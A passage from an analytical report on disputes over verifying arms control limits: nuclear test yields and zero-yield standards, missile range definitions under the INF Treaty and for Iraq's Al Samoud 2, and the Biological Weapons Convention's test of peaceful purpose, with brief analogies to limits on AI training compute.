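The two governments tried it in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada that August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk on September 14. Both teams used cables as well as seismometers. The Soviet Union also disclosed the yields of five earlier tests. American seismologists could then use known yields to calibrate their formula for the Soviet site. One later seismic analysis estimated the yield of the September explosion at about 112 kilotons.

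On June 1, 1990, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols to the 1974 treaty and its companion on civilian explosions, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The protocols required a party planning a weapon test above 50 kilotons to let the other side measure it on site. The treaties took effect that December, but the Soviet Union had conducted its last test in October, so American teams never used this right in the Soviet Union.

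The two governments thus dealt with the uncertainty without ever agreeing on whether the earlier tests were violations. They could do this because they disagreed about a quantity, and both could measure the same explosion. The same remedy might work for a dispute over an AI training limit, if the parties could find a way to jointly measure the compute used in a known training run.

### One limit for canals and weapons

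The 1974 treaty did not cover nuclear explosions for civilian purposes. The Soviet Union had a programme of these, for jobs such as digging canals and creating reservoirs. A nuclear explosive for digging a canal is physically like any other nuclear device. Its designers can put instruments around it to learn how well the design works, and a distant seismometer records the same kind of signal whatever the explosion is for. If canal builders had been allowed 300 kilotons, weapon designers could have tested a 300-kiloton warhead by using it to dig a canal.

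Negotiators closed this gap with the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976, which applied the same 150-kiloton limit to each civilian explosion. Neither government could then excuse a larger explosion by saying it was for a civilian project, such as digging a canal. Engineers who needed more could fire a group of charges, provided that the other side could verify that each stayed within the limit. The ABM Treaty, by contrast, exempted space-tracking radars, and Soviet diplomats used that exemption to defend the Krasnoyarsk radar.

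Chemical explosions can produce a seismic signal similar to that of a nuclear test. Khalturin and colleagues list eight canal blasts near Bukhara, in Uzbekistan, in 1983, each using between 1,690 and 4,140 tons of chemical explosive. Their magnitudes ranged from 4.5 to 4.8. The Semipalatinsk formula gives about the same magnitudes for nuclear tests of roughly one to three kilotons. This similarity hardly mattered under a 150-kiloton limit, but became much more important once governments set out to ban every nuclear test.

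### What "zero yield" means

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It sets no numerical threshold, makes no exception for civilian purposes, and does not define a nuclear explosion.

Weapons laboratories run experiments that use conventional explosives to compress a little plutonium. Some atoms split and release neutrons, which split other atoms. This chain reaction dies out in a subcritical experiment but sustains itself and grows in a supercritical one. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), the states that negotiated the treaty all understand it to ban any explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. On this reading, "zero yield" allows subcritical experiments, even though they release a trace of nuclear energy, and forbids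 hydronuclear tests, which go slightly past the critical point.

The line is fairly clear in physics but almost impossible to observe from outside. Both kinds of experiment can take place underground in a sealed steel vessel, with similar equipment, and the conventional explosive may release more energy than the plutonium does. The Arms Control Association's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* concedes that very small nuclear explosions can be hard to detect without short-notice inspections. The treaty allows these inspections only once it is in force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. In February 2026, nine of those ratifications were missing. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

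The American charges against Russia concern experiments of this kind. The State Department first said that Russia had "probably" conducted nuclear weapons-related tests at its Arctic site, Novaya Zemlya, between 1995 and 2018. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* quotes a later finding that Russian experiments had created nuclear yield and were not consistent with "the U.S. 'zero-yield' standard". Russia denies having tested. Because the finding applies an American standard, the two countries could disagree about the rule as well as the facts. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons testing* recommends that American, Russian and Chinese experts discuss the standard directly and open their test sites to one another.

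### The alleged Chinese test of June 22, 2020

The charge against China is more specific. On February 6, 2026, US under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on June 22, 2020, and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, also alleged that China hid its testing by decoupling, which means exploding a device in a large underground cavity so that the space around it weakens the shock before it reaches the rock.

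Another American official, Christopher Yeaw, later gave the evidence, a magnitude 2.75 tremor from China's Lop Nur test site recorded by a station about 450 miles away in Kazakhstan. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

The treaty's monitoring organisation was less sure. Floyd (2026), its executive secretary, reported two very small events 12 seconds apart. The coordinates he gave are nearly 60 kilometres apart, though locations estimated from such weak signals can be quite inaccurate. The network can identify tests of about 500 tons or more. These events were far below that, and Floyd said the data alone were not enough to judge their cause with confidence. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR, which Liang quotes, found that the signal had strong compressional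 waves relative to its shear waves. Explosions produce this pattern because they push outward in all directions, but some earthquakes can show it too, especially when the evidence comes largely from one station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

Several different kinds of event could have produced this magnitude. By the Semipalatinsk formula, which is only a rough guide for another site and so small a signal, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about five tons of TNT. Liang cites a 2012 National Academies report that found decoupling in hard rock reduces the signal by a factor of 20 to 40. On that assumption, the explosion could have been 110 to 220 tons, which agrees with the American account. But Khalturin and colleagues found that mining companies usually fire their charges in sequence, which makes a blast's magnitude about 1.5 to 2 units lower than it could be. A mining blast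 with 300 to 1,400 tons of chemical explosive could therefore produce the same magnitude.

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched three days of recordings for weak signals that matched earlier events in the region. His program found 30 candidates, 12 of them on June 22, and routine processing had missed all but one. Their timing suggested that most of the 30 came from mining and other industry, although no analyst had yet confirmed the new ones. Kitov also notes that hiding a one-kiloton test by decoupling would take a cavity about 20 metres in radius, and that in hard rock the gases might leak through cracks and reveal the test. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test in satellite images, but a carefully concealed test could also have left none.

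The public evidence does not establish that China conducted a nuclear test, though the American government may have better evidence. DiNanno claimed to know that the Chinese military had concealed the tests because it recognised that they broke its commitments, which he could not have learned from seismic data.

### Denials and countercharges

China called the accusation groundless and said Washington was "fabricating pretexts for its own resumption of nuclear tests". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026) cited Floyd's earlier statement that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test, and treated it as full proof of innocence. But the network cannot reliably identify tests below 500 tons, so the lack of a detection does not rule out a smaller one.

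The suspicion of a pretext has some basis. Trump announced on October 30, 2025, three months before the public charge, that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The State Department's compliance report of April 2025 had not mentioned Chinese tests, as TWZ noted. But American officials had raised concerns about Lop Nur since 2019, and they may have declassified the rest of their information when it became useful. It is also unclear what Trump meant. His energy secretary said that the tests would not include nuclear explosions. Yeaw later said that China and Russia had set the standard, according to the Star Tribune. Since Washington accuses both countries of conducting small nuclear explosions, testing "on an equal basis" could come to include small American nuclear explosions.

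American officials pressed China about the alleged tests at confidential meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, according to *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (Williams, 2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal. In October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration wanted each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. Such visits could show what a site is being used for now, but they might reveal little about a very small explosion in 2020.

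The United States was also trying to improve its instruments. On September 30, 2026, it set off a chemical explosion in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). An experiment like this can teach scientists how to detect a hidden test and how to hide one. A foreign government with only seismic records would have struggled to confirm that the explosive was chemical.

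Russia says it still observes its moratorium on testing. In November its representative in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, warned that Russia would respond if the United States or others resumed testing, according to *Ульянов* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet RT. Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) reported that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were in Namibia that month to practise the CTBT's on-site inspections. The experts have no right to inspect Lop Nur or Novaya Zemlya until the treaty enters into force.

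## Missiles tested near range limits, 1987 to 2019

A missile has no single true range, unlike an underground nuclear explosion, which has one true yield even if seismologists can only estimate it. The distance a missile flies depends on its payload, how much fuel it burns and the path it takes, and its owner can change all of these between flights. Governments that limited missiles by range therefore had to decide which flight would count.

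### Why range varies

A ballistic missile burns its fuel early in the flight and then coasts, like a thrown stone. Over short distances, and ignoring air resistance, its range is roughly:

range = v² × sin(2θ) / g

Here v is the missile's speed when the engine stops, θ is its angle of climb at that moment, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A missile moving at 1,213 metres a second flies furthest, about 150 kilometres, at an angle of 45 degrees. At the same speed but an angle of 70 degrees, it flies about 96 kilometres. Its operators can also shorten the flight by shutting off the engine early.

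Payload matters because a lighter missile ends up moving faster:

v = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch / mass after the fuel has burned)

A hypothetical missile weighs 2,000 kilograms at launch, including 1,000 kilograms of fuel and a 300-kilogram warhead, and flies 150 kilometres. If its owner cuts the warhead to 200 kilograms, the missile's final speed rises by about 8%. Range increases with the square of speed, so it rises by about 16%, to 174 kilometres. An observer who saw only the longer flight could not tell whether the owner had built a longer-range missile or put a lighter warhead on the old one.

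A cruise missile is more like a small aircraft, with wings that hold it up and an engine that runs for most of the flight. It can turn, and its range depends on its altitude and route as well as its fuel. The distance from launch to landing may be much shorter than the distance it could have flown.

### Two definitions in the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty divided missiles in its banned range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres into "shorter-range" (up to 1,000 kilometres) and "intermediate-range" (above 1,000 kilometres). The treaty's text (Reagan Library, 1987) defines range differently for new ballistic missiles and new cruise missiles.

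The INF Treaty defined a ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it. This rule suited a weapon whose path the other side could track and predict. A ballistic missile that had flown beyond 5,500 kilometres therefore counted as a strategic missile, which the treaty did not limit, even if all its other tests were much shorter.

A cruise missile's range was the greatest distance it could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion". Under this rule, a missile that had never flown more than 400 kilometres was still illegal if its fuel could carry it 500. The Congressional Research Service points out that one observed flight would rarely establish this distance. Analysts would also need estimates of the missile's weight and fuel capacity.

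The INF Treaty allowed missiles of any range on ships and aircraft. Engineers often test naval missiles on land, so the treaty also allowed them to launch these missiles from a fixed launcher at a test site, if the launcher was used only for testing. The missile could not be one "to be used in a ground-based mode". This condition depended on the missile's intended use, and it became important in the dispute over the 9M729.

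### Iraq's Al Samoud 2

The UN Security Council set a much lower limit for Iraq after the Gulf War. Its 1991 resolution banned ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres but let Iraq develop shorter-range ones under inspection. The inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. While they were away, Iraqi engineers developed the Al Samoud 2, a liquid-fuelled missile built around the engine of the Soviet SA-2 anti-aircraft missile.

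Iraq declared to UNMOVIC, the UN inspection commission, that its new missile had flown beyond the 150-kilometre limit in several tests. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, told diplomats that 13 of 40 flights had exceeded the limit, according to *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits*. Blix (2003) reported in *An Update on Inspection*, his January 27 statement to the Security Council, that the longest flight was 183 kilometres.

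Iraqi officials told Blix that the finished missile would have a range of less than 150 kilometres. They argued that the test missiles had flown too far because they were lighter than the final version, which would carry a full warhead and guidance system. "They have a point," the missile specialist Aaron Karp said in a news report reproduced by the Global Policy Forum. The claim was physically plausible, since the longest flight was only 22% over the limit and a modest reduction in weight can add that much range.

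But this defence was weak under the rules. According to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005), the UN's monitoring plan covered any delivery system capable of exceeding 150 kilometres "regardless of payload". A missile that stayed within the limit with a heavy warhead but exceeded it with a light one was therefore illegal. Otherwise the rule could not have restrained Iraq, because its army could have chosen the lighter warhead at any time.

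On February 11 and 12, experts from the United States, Germany, Britain, Russia, China, France and Ukraine met in New York to assess the missile. They used Iraq's own data to estimate how far it could fly, because conditions on the day can affect test flights near a limit. They concluded unanimously that both declared versions could exceed 150 kilometres, and UNMOVIC ruled the missile prohibited, according to Blix's *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*. France, Germany and Russia opposed the coming war, so it is hard to attribute the panel's unanimity to American pressure.

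The inspectors also had evidence that didn't depend on estimating range. In 1994 their predecessors had told Iraq to keep missile diameters below 600 millimetres, and in 1997 they had forbidden it to use engines from certain anti-aircraft missiles in ballistic missiles. The Al Samoud 2 was 760 millimetres wide, up from 500 in the previous version. A tank that wide holds about 2.3 times as much fuel per metre of length. The wider body also had room for two engines side by side, although UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* (2003) says the inspectors found no sign that Iraq was trying this.

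UNMOVIC later concluded that range alone was not enough to judge a missile still under development, because its makers could change the fuel load, payload or burn time afterwards. A diameter limit is cruder and could prohibit a wide missile that would never fly 150 kilometres, but an inspector can check it with a tape measure before the first flight. Iraq never formally accepted these engineering limits, but it produced no missiles that exceeded them while inspectors were in the country.

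Iraq accepted the ruling and began destroying the missiles under supervision on March 1. By March 13 it had destroyed 61 missiles and 35 warheads, according to a joint statement by the inspectors published by the UN's nuclear agency (IAEA, 2003). A United Nations account of Blix's final briefing in June put the number of missiles at 50. The work was unfinished when the inspectors withdrew on March 18, the day before the war began.

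Victor Mizin, a Russian former inspector, saw the violation as undramatic and the ban "more as a political move" to show that the UN was in control. His comments appear in a copy of the news report kept by CASI, a group that campaigned against the sanctions on Iraq. He was probably right that an extra 33 kilometres made little military difference. But the panel had applied the rule as written, and enforcing the limit only against large violations would in effect have raised it.

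The panel could not reach a conclusion about a second missile, the solid-fuelled Al Fatah. Iraq gave its range as 144 kilometres, but one had flown 161. The experts asked for more data, and the war began before the inspectors could get it. Reporters later asked Blix about claims that Iraq was firing illegal missiles in the war. He said he thought they were Al Fatahs with a range of around 150 kilometres or "a wee bit" different, according to UN News' *Blix sees no evidence Iraq has used banned weapons* (2003).

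Iraq began destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles just under five weeks after Blix's January statement. UNMOVIC could rule on the missile because the Security Council had given it that authority over Iraq after a military defeat. The INF Treaty gave no outside body similar authority over the United States and Russia, and their rights to inspect each other under it had expired in May 2001.

### The RS-26 and the single long flight

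Some American senators saw the weakness in the ballistic-missile definition before they approved the INF Treaty. In 1988 they asked whether the Soviet Union could build a missile like the SS-20, one of the main weapons the treaty was meant to eliminate, and exempt it from the ban by first testing it beyond 5,500 kilometres. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, confirmed that a single such test would be enough.

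The State Department then qualified this answer in a letter. If the long flight used a different configuration from the later, shorter ones, such as fewer warheads, the missile might count as a new type that the treaty covered. The department did not say in the letter whether Moscow agreed, but it confirmed that a missile flown in the same configuration at both distances would be outside the treaty.

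Russia's RS-26, or Rubezh, a solid-fuelled missile carried on a road vehicle, came very close to the case the senators had described. CSIS's *RS-26 Rubezh* lists five test flights. The first, in September 2011, failed after eight kilometres. In May 2012 the missile flew 5,800 kilometres with a single light warhead, from Plesetsk in northern Russia to the Kura range in Kamchatka. The next three flights, in October 2012, June 2013 and March 2015, each covered about 2,000 kilometres, from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia to Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. CSIS reports that the October 2012 flight carried a heavier payload.

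Critics said the 5,800-kilometre flight was a way to get around the treaty. Unnamed American intelligence officials told a reporter in 2013 that Russia was calling an intermediate-range missile intercontinental because it would otherwise be illegal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Missile Test Creates Confusion and Opposition in Washington* disputed this, noting that the missile had already flown an intercontinental distance and that both Russia and the United States sometimes tested long-range missiles over short distances. In the mid-2000s the US Navy flew a Trident missile 2,200 kilometres, although its full range was well over 7,400.

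The Trident comparison supports the point that a short flight doesn't reveal a missile's maximum range. It is less relevant to the treaty, which never applied to submarine-launched missiles. Russia's SS-25 is a closer comparison because it was a road-mobile intercontinental missile that Russia had also fired from Kapustin Yar to Sary Shagan. In *About the Complaints Made Regarding Russia’s Alleged Violations*, the retired Russian general Dvorkin (2013) wrote that such short tests had always taken place and that critics could make the same charge against any intercontinental missile.

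Russia also had a technical reason to use that route. It tests its missile-defence radars at Sary Shagan, so engineers who wanted to know whether a new warhead could get past such radars had to fire it there. After the 2013 test, a Russian deputy prime minister described the RS-26 as a killer of missile defences.

Still, the comparisons leave out that the RS-26, unlike the older missiles, exceeded the treaty's 5,500-kilometre limit by just 300 kilometres in its only successful long flight, and did so with a light warhead. If a heavier, more realistic payload would have kept it below the limit, the RS-26 was in practice an intermediate-range missile that met the definition of an intercontinental one. Under the State Department's 1988 letter, the change of payload might even have brought it within the ban. Outsiders did not know enough about the payloads to judge, and the United States never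 formally accused Russia of violating the treaty with this missile.

The classification would have had a drawback for Russia, because a deployed RS-26 would have counted against its limits on strategic missiles under New START, the US-Russian treaty of 2010. But Russia cancelled an exhibition of the missile for American inspectors in November 2015, and reportedly shelved the programme in 2018 in favour of another weapon.

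On November 21, 2024, Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a missile that President Putin called Oreshnik. The Pentagon said it was based on the RS-26, according to The War Zone's *The Story Of Russia's Secretive RS-26 Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile* (2024). Russia appears to have launched it from Kapustin Yar, about 800 kilometres from the target. The Russian government described Oreshnik as medium- or intermediate-range, a label it had no legal reason to avoid after the INF Treaty ended.

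The strike supports the critics' view of how the RS-26 design was best used. It doesn't establish that the missile was illegal in 2012, because the treaty's rule depended on the distance flown in tests. Podvig, who was among the analysts who disputed the charge of a violation in 2013, wrote on the day of the strike that the RS-26 had been tested beyond 5,500 kilometres but was "in effect an intermediate-range missile". His two positions are compatible because of the loophole, which left a missile tested beyond that distance outside the treaty's ban even if it was best suited to intermediate range.

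### The 9M729 and its two kinds of test

The United States left the INF Treaty over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. In November 2018, Washington first explained publicly how Russia had developed it, in a press briefing published as *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*.

By this account, Russia began developing the missile in secret, probably by the mid-2000s. It first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, which looked like a lawful test of a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres, which looked like a lawful test of a short-range ground weapon. Together, the tests showed that the missile could cover a forbidden distance and that it worked from a vehicle. Coats added that Russia was testing other, permitted cruise missiles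 at the same site and probably expected these to conceal the violation.

This is another example of the problem of combination, which could recur if a developer split AI training into separately permitted jobs. If the 9M729 was a ground weapon, however, its long flights were violations when they took place, because the exemption for fixed launchers applied only to missiles that were not for use on the ground. An observer watching one of those flights could not have known that it was a violation, because the missile's purpose became visible only when it appeared on a vehicle.

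This helps explain why the United States took so long to accuse Russia. American officials knew by 2008 that Russia was testing a new cruise missile. Under Secretary of State Rose Gottemoeller later told Congress that they at first had no reason to rule out a naval or air-launched weapon, and learned that it was a ground system only as the tests went on. Some members of Congress suspected that the Obama administration had kept quiet to protect the New START treaty while the Senate was considering it. Both explanations could be partly true.

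The American case depended on showing that the two series of tests involved the same missile. Washington said it had given Moscow the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and Russia's own designation for the launcher vehicle. It did not publish the flight data, so outsiders could not check that the missile was the same.

Some indirect evidence came from a Russian news outlet, which reported in October 2014 that a cruise missile had flown 2,600 kilometres in a test the year before. It quoted a Defence Ministry source who said this was a naval missile, launched from a land platform to save money. The Congressional Research Service found no public sign that Russian officials had offered this explanation to the Americans, although it would have been a natural one if the missile really was naval. According to Coats, Russia refused to answer any questions about the long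 flights.

Russian officials acknowledged the 9M729 only after the United States made its designation public in late 2017. They then described it as an improved version of a missile in the Iskander system, a family of short-range ground weapons, and said that it had flown to its maximum range on September 18, 2017, covering less than 480 kilometres. Even if this was accurate, a single flight could not prove that the missile complied, because range under the treaty meant how far it could fly on a full load of fuel. A crew could have shortened the flight by partly filling the tank or choosing an inefficient route.

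Russia's earlier silence about the missile makes its account harder to believe, and Russia had a motive to cheat. In 2007 its defence minister told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so that it could deploy such missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. The American account also fits the known tests better than the Russian one. But without the flight data, the public case depends largely on trusting American intelligence agencies.

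Russia also accused the United States of violating the treaty, citing its armed drones and the rockets it used as targets in missile-defence tests, some of which flew about 1,000 kilometres. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift, which arguably covers drones. American officials replied that the targets had never carried weapons, and that drones return and can be reused.

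The charge Russia pressed hardest concerned the Mk-41 launcher, which the United States had installed at a missile-defence site in Romania and planned to install at another in Poland. On American warships, the Mk-41 can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles as well as interceptors, so Russia argued that on land it was a banned cruise-missile launcher. The United States answered that it had never tested the launcher with a ground-launched cruise missile, which the treaty's definition required for a launcher to be banned, and that the land version lacked the software, fire-control hardware and other equipment needed to launch a Tomahawk. This answer was legally sound, but Russian observers could not tell from outside that the software was missing, and the treaty did not require the land version to look different from the one on ships.

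In Geneva in January 2019, Russian diplomats reportedly proposed that each side answer the other's complaint. Russia would display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach a forbidden range, and the United States would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles of that range. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting equipment. A demonstration arranged by Russia would have had the same weakness as the 2017 flight unless American experts could check the fuel tank and choose the flight path.

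Russia went ahead with its own display on January 23 for journalists and foreign military attachés. Russian officials showed the 9M729's launch canister and said the missile was slightly longer than the older 9M728 because it had a larger warhead and guidance system, not because it carried more fuel. American and NATO officials stayed away and dismissed the event as public relations. They were right that observers could not determine the missile's range from a closed canister. When the treaty ended that August, the United States and Russia still disagreed about the range.

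## Biodefence research and the test of peaceful purpose, 1972 to 2026

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC) has no numerical threshold like the missile range limits that parties to the INF Treaty could argue about. It allows a government to keep a dangerous microbe for peaceful purposes but not for weapons, and it has no inspectors to check which purpose the government has. The convention has 189 member states, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*.

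### What Article I forbids

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which the National Academies reprint, has two clauses. The first bars states from developing, producing, stockpiling or keeping microbes and toxins of "types and in quantities" that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful ...". The second applies the same ban to weapons and delivery equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", and makes no exception for protective work.

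The clause on agents is a purpose test. Tucker (2004), in *Biological Threat Assessment*, explains that the drafters worded it broadly so that new technology would not make the treaty obsolete. But the wording leaves open how much of a lethal microbe a government may keep for defence. The amount can't be zero, because scientists often need some of a microbe to test whether a vaccine, mask or detector works against it. A government with no wish to attack anyone therefore has a good reason to keep small amounts of the agents it fears most.

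The convention doesn't mention research either. A British draft of July 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing the forbidden agents and weapons, and an earlier British paper would have opened suspicious research to international investigation. American and Soviet diplomats left the word out of the final text, according to Leitenberg's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*. When President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, his government's policy still allowed research into their offensive aspects where needed to work out defences.

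The amount of an agent that a programme produces can help outsiders judge its purpose. Producing tonnes would be hard to justify as vaccine research. Small amounts are much weaker evidence of a programme's purpose, because a government could later grow a large stock from a small one.

Secrecy can also suggest a weapons programme, but governments have defensive reasons for it, such as hiding gaps in their protection. In 1993 Russia's foreign intelligence service listed signs of a weapons programme, including secret research, high-security laboratories, unusually large vaccine stocks and troops training to use biological weapons. The training would be hard to explain innocently, but a country with a serious biodefence programme might well have all the rest. An American list from the same year compared weapons plants with legitimate facilities on 40 features, and Leitenberg thought it distinguished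 weapons plants from commercial ones reasonably well. A military biodefence laboratory is harder to distinguish from a weapons programme, since it may handle the same agents and be just as secretive.

In 1970 Leitenberg studied whether an analyst could tell if research was meant for offence or defence. He concluded that this was perhaps possible, but that the answer depended largely on what the analyst already knew or suspected about the country's whole programme. He admitted that this was circular. An analyst who distrusts a country will tend to read its research as offensive and then treat the research as a reason for distrust.

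A government's own account of its intent is little help in judging whether its research is peaceful. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people to turn diseases into weapons, and Iraq began a crash biological weapons programme in the late 1980s. Both said their work was defensive. American intelligence agencies suspected otherwise but did not learn the full extent of the programmes until officials from both countries defected.

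### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, September 4, 2001) disclosed three secret American projects, all of which copied steps that an attacker might take.

The CIA began Clear Vision in 1997, when it had reports that at least one country was trying to buy a small Soviet-designed bomb for spreading germs. The agency tried and failed to obtain one, so it had a replica built and tested to find out how dangerous the original was. The replica had no fuse, and the testers used harmless substitutes for the germs.

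In Project Bacchus, Pentagon experts built a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment that anyone could buy. They wanted to know how easily terrorists could do the same. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) reports that they apparently also wanted to learn whether such a plant gives off signs that could reveal it. This factory, too, made only harmless substitutes.

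Under Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described in a journal, and to test the American vaccine against it. The United States had asked Russia for a sample but not received one. Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said work on the strain had not started and legal reviews were continuing.

The government argued that the projects were legal because their purpose was protective. Lawyers at the CIA and the White House approved Clear Vision on this ground, and Pentagon lawyers approved the anthrax plan. A Russian official, Alexander Gorbovsky, objected that the convention allowed work on vaccines but not the creation of a new anthrax strain, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001). But the convention's clause on agents allows new strains if their type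 and quantity have a peaceful justification, and a small amount for testing a vaccine plausibly does.

The case against Clear Vision was stronger because the project concerned a weapon. Critics argued that the clause on weapons is unconditional, so it forbids building a germ bomb for any reason. They said the drafters had good reason for this, because if a defensive purpose could excuse munitions as well as biological agents, a state could acquire every component of a biological weapon under cover of defence, and nobody could judge whether it was complying. One official said that "a bomb is a bomb is a bomb," and another, at the State Department, had made much the same case as the critics inside the government, arguing that even a partial model was illegal.

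One member of the Bush administration replied that the convention allowed research on germ munitions as well as microbes for "protective or defensive purposes". But the protective exception appears only in the clause on agents. A better defence is that the weapons clause covers equipment "designed" for hostile use, and the CIA designed its replica for a laboratory test. That reading is possible, but it makes intent matter in the one part of Article I that seemed not to depend on it. The departments that reviewed Clear Vision after its tests ended in 2000 could not agree, and the CIA closed the project that year. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, called the secret research "foolish, but not illegal".

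He objected to the secrecy. Since the late 1980s, member states had exchanged annual declarations about their biodefence work, meant to build confidence. The United States had presented its declarations as a model but left these projects out. Former officials said that even the White House didn't know about the Nevada factory. Tucker thought Washington would almost certainly have accused Iran of a violation if Iran had done the same work in secret, and some Clinton administration officials had similar worries about how the projects would look. A European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it easier for other countries to pass off their own work as biodefence.

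No government called a formal meeting about the projects, and the September 11 attacks came a week after the disclosures. Leonard gave a more general explanation for the quiet response, saying that arguable violations rarely become big issues "unless they are picked up by some party for rather extraneous reasons".

American biodefence grew quickly after the attacks. Tucker puts the civilian budget at $414 million in 2001 and the request for 2005 at about $7.6 billion. An official who ran part of the new work said his scientists would not make microbes more dangerous just to see what happened, but might have to test such a change if intelligence showed that an enemy had already made it. Tucker replied that other countries would still see American scientists creating dangerous microbes and could not be sure why. They might start similar work to protect themselves and alarm their neighbours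 in turn. He proposed that the United States declare every biodefence project, including classified ones, while leaving out details that could help an attacker.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

Six weeks before the disclosures, the United States had rejected a draft agreement that would have required such declarations. The agreement, a protocol to the convention, provided mainly for declarations of relevant facilities, visits to some of them, and investigations of suspected violations. States had been negotiating for six and a half years. According to *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, by Pearson, Dando and Sims, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported the chairman's 218-page compromise text as the basis for an agreement in the last week of July 2001.

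The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, then said that his government would not accept the protocol even with changes. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argued mainly that it would not catch cheats. He contrasted it with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors. Relatively few plants make the key ingredients of chemical weapons, and those plants have recognisable features, so an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. States would therefore declare an almost random selection of sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those, mostly in countries that were unlikely to be cheating. Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections imaginable would not produce accurate or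 complete information.

He also thought the visits would do harm. A visitor to a drug company could infer the size of its market from the capacity of its plant, or learn from the layout how it produced so efficiently. The draft let companies conceal such things, but a company that did so might look guilty. Rivals or hostile governments could then make unfounded allegations that the company could refute only by revealing its secrets. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks, so it would be harmed most if inspectors exposed weaknesses in its defences.

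The complaints that inspectors would learn too little and that they would learn too much can both be true, because a visitor can see a production line but not what its owner intends to do with it.

Supporters of the protocol aimed to make a government considering cheating less confident that it could hide the work, not to find every hidden laboratory. The Arms Control Association argued before the rejection that the protocol would make weapons work more difficult and less attractive, and that it gave the United States generous terms on every point Washington had called critical. Mahley himself acknowledged that the biodefence provisions included several American demands. His point about random samples is also much stronger against routine visits than against investigations, which would have gone to specific sites under suspicion.

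The September disclosures cast doubt on how candid the American explanation had been. Officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep the biodefence projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. Inspectors would probably have been able to visit the Ohio laboratory chosen to make the anthrax strain. Asked whether the secrecy of the projects had anything to do with the decision, Clarke answered "Absolutely not", but her next remark, that the protocol would have made biodefence very hard, was close to what the officials had said.

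The talks might have failed anyway. Mahley complained that some states wanted countries to end their joint export controls on sensitive technology as part of the deal, which the United States would not accept. But the United States also declined to support further negotiations, as Whitehair and Brugger reported, and the talks collapsed.

### Charges without inspectors

This left states with two procedures from 1972. Under Article V, they promise to consult one another about problems, and later conferences added the option of a formal meeting open to all members. Under Article VI, a state can complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. The convention contains little detail on how an investigation would work.

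On May 6, 2002, US Under Secretary of State John Bolton said that Cuba had "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort", but he gave no evidence. Another official said the government chose the word "effort" because "program" would suggest something more substantial. Secretary of State Colin Powell said that Cuba had the capacity for such research. Any country with a modern biotechnology industry had the same capacity.

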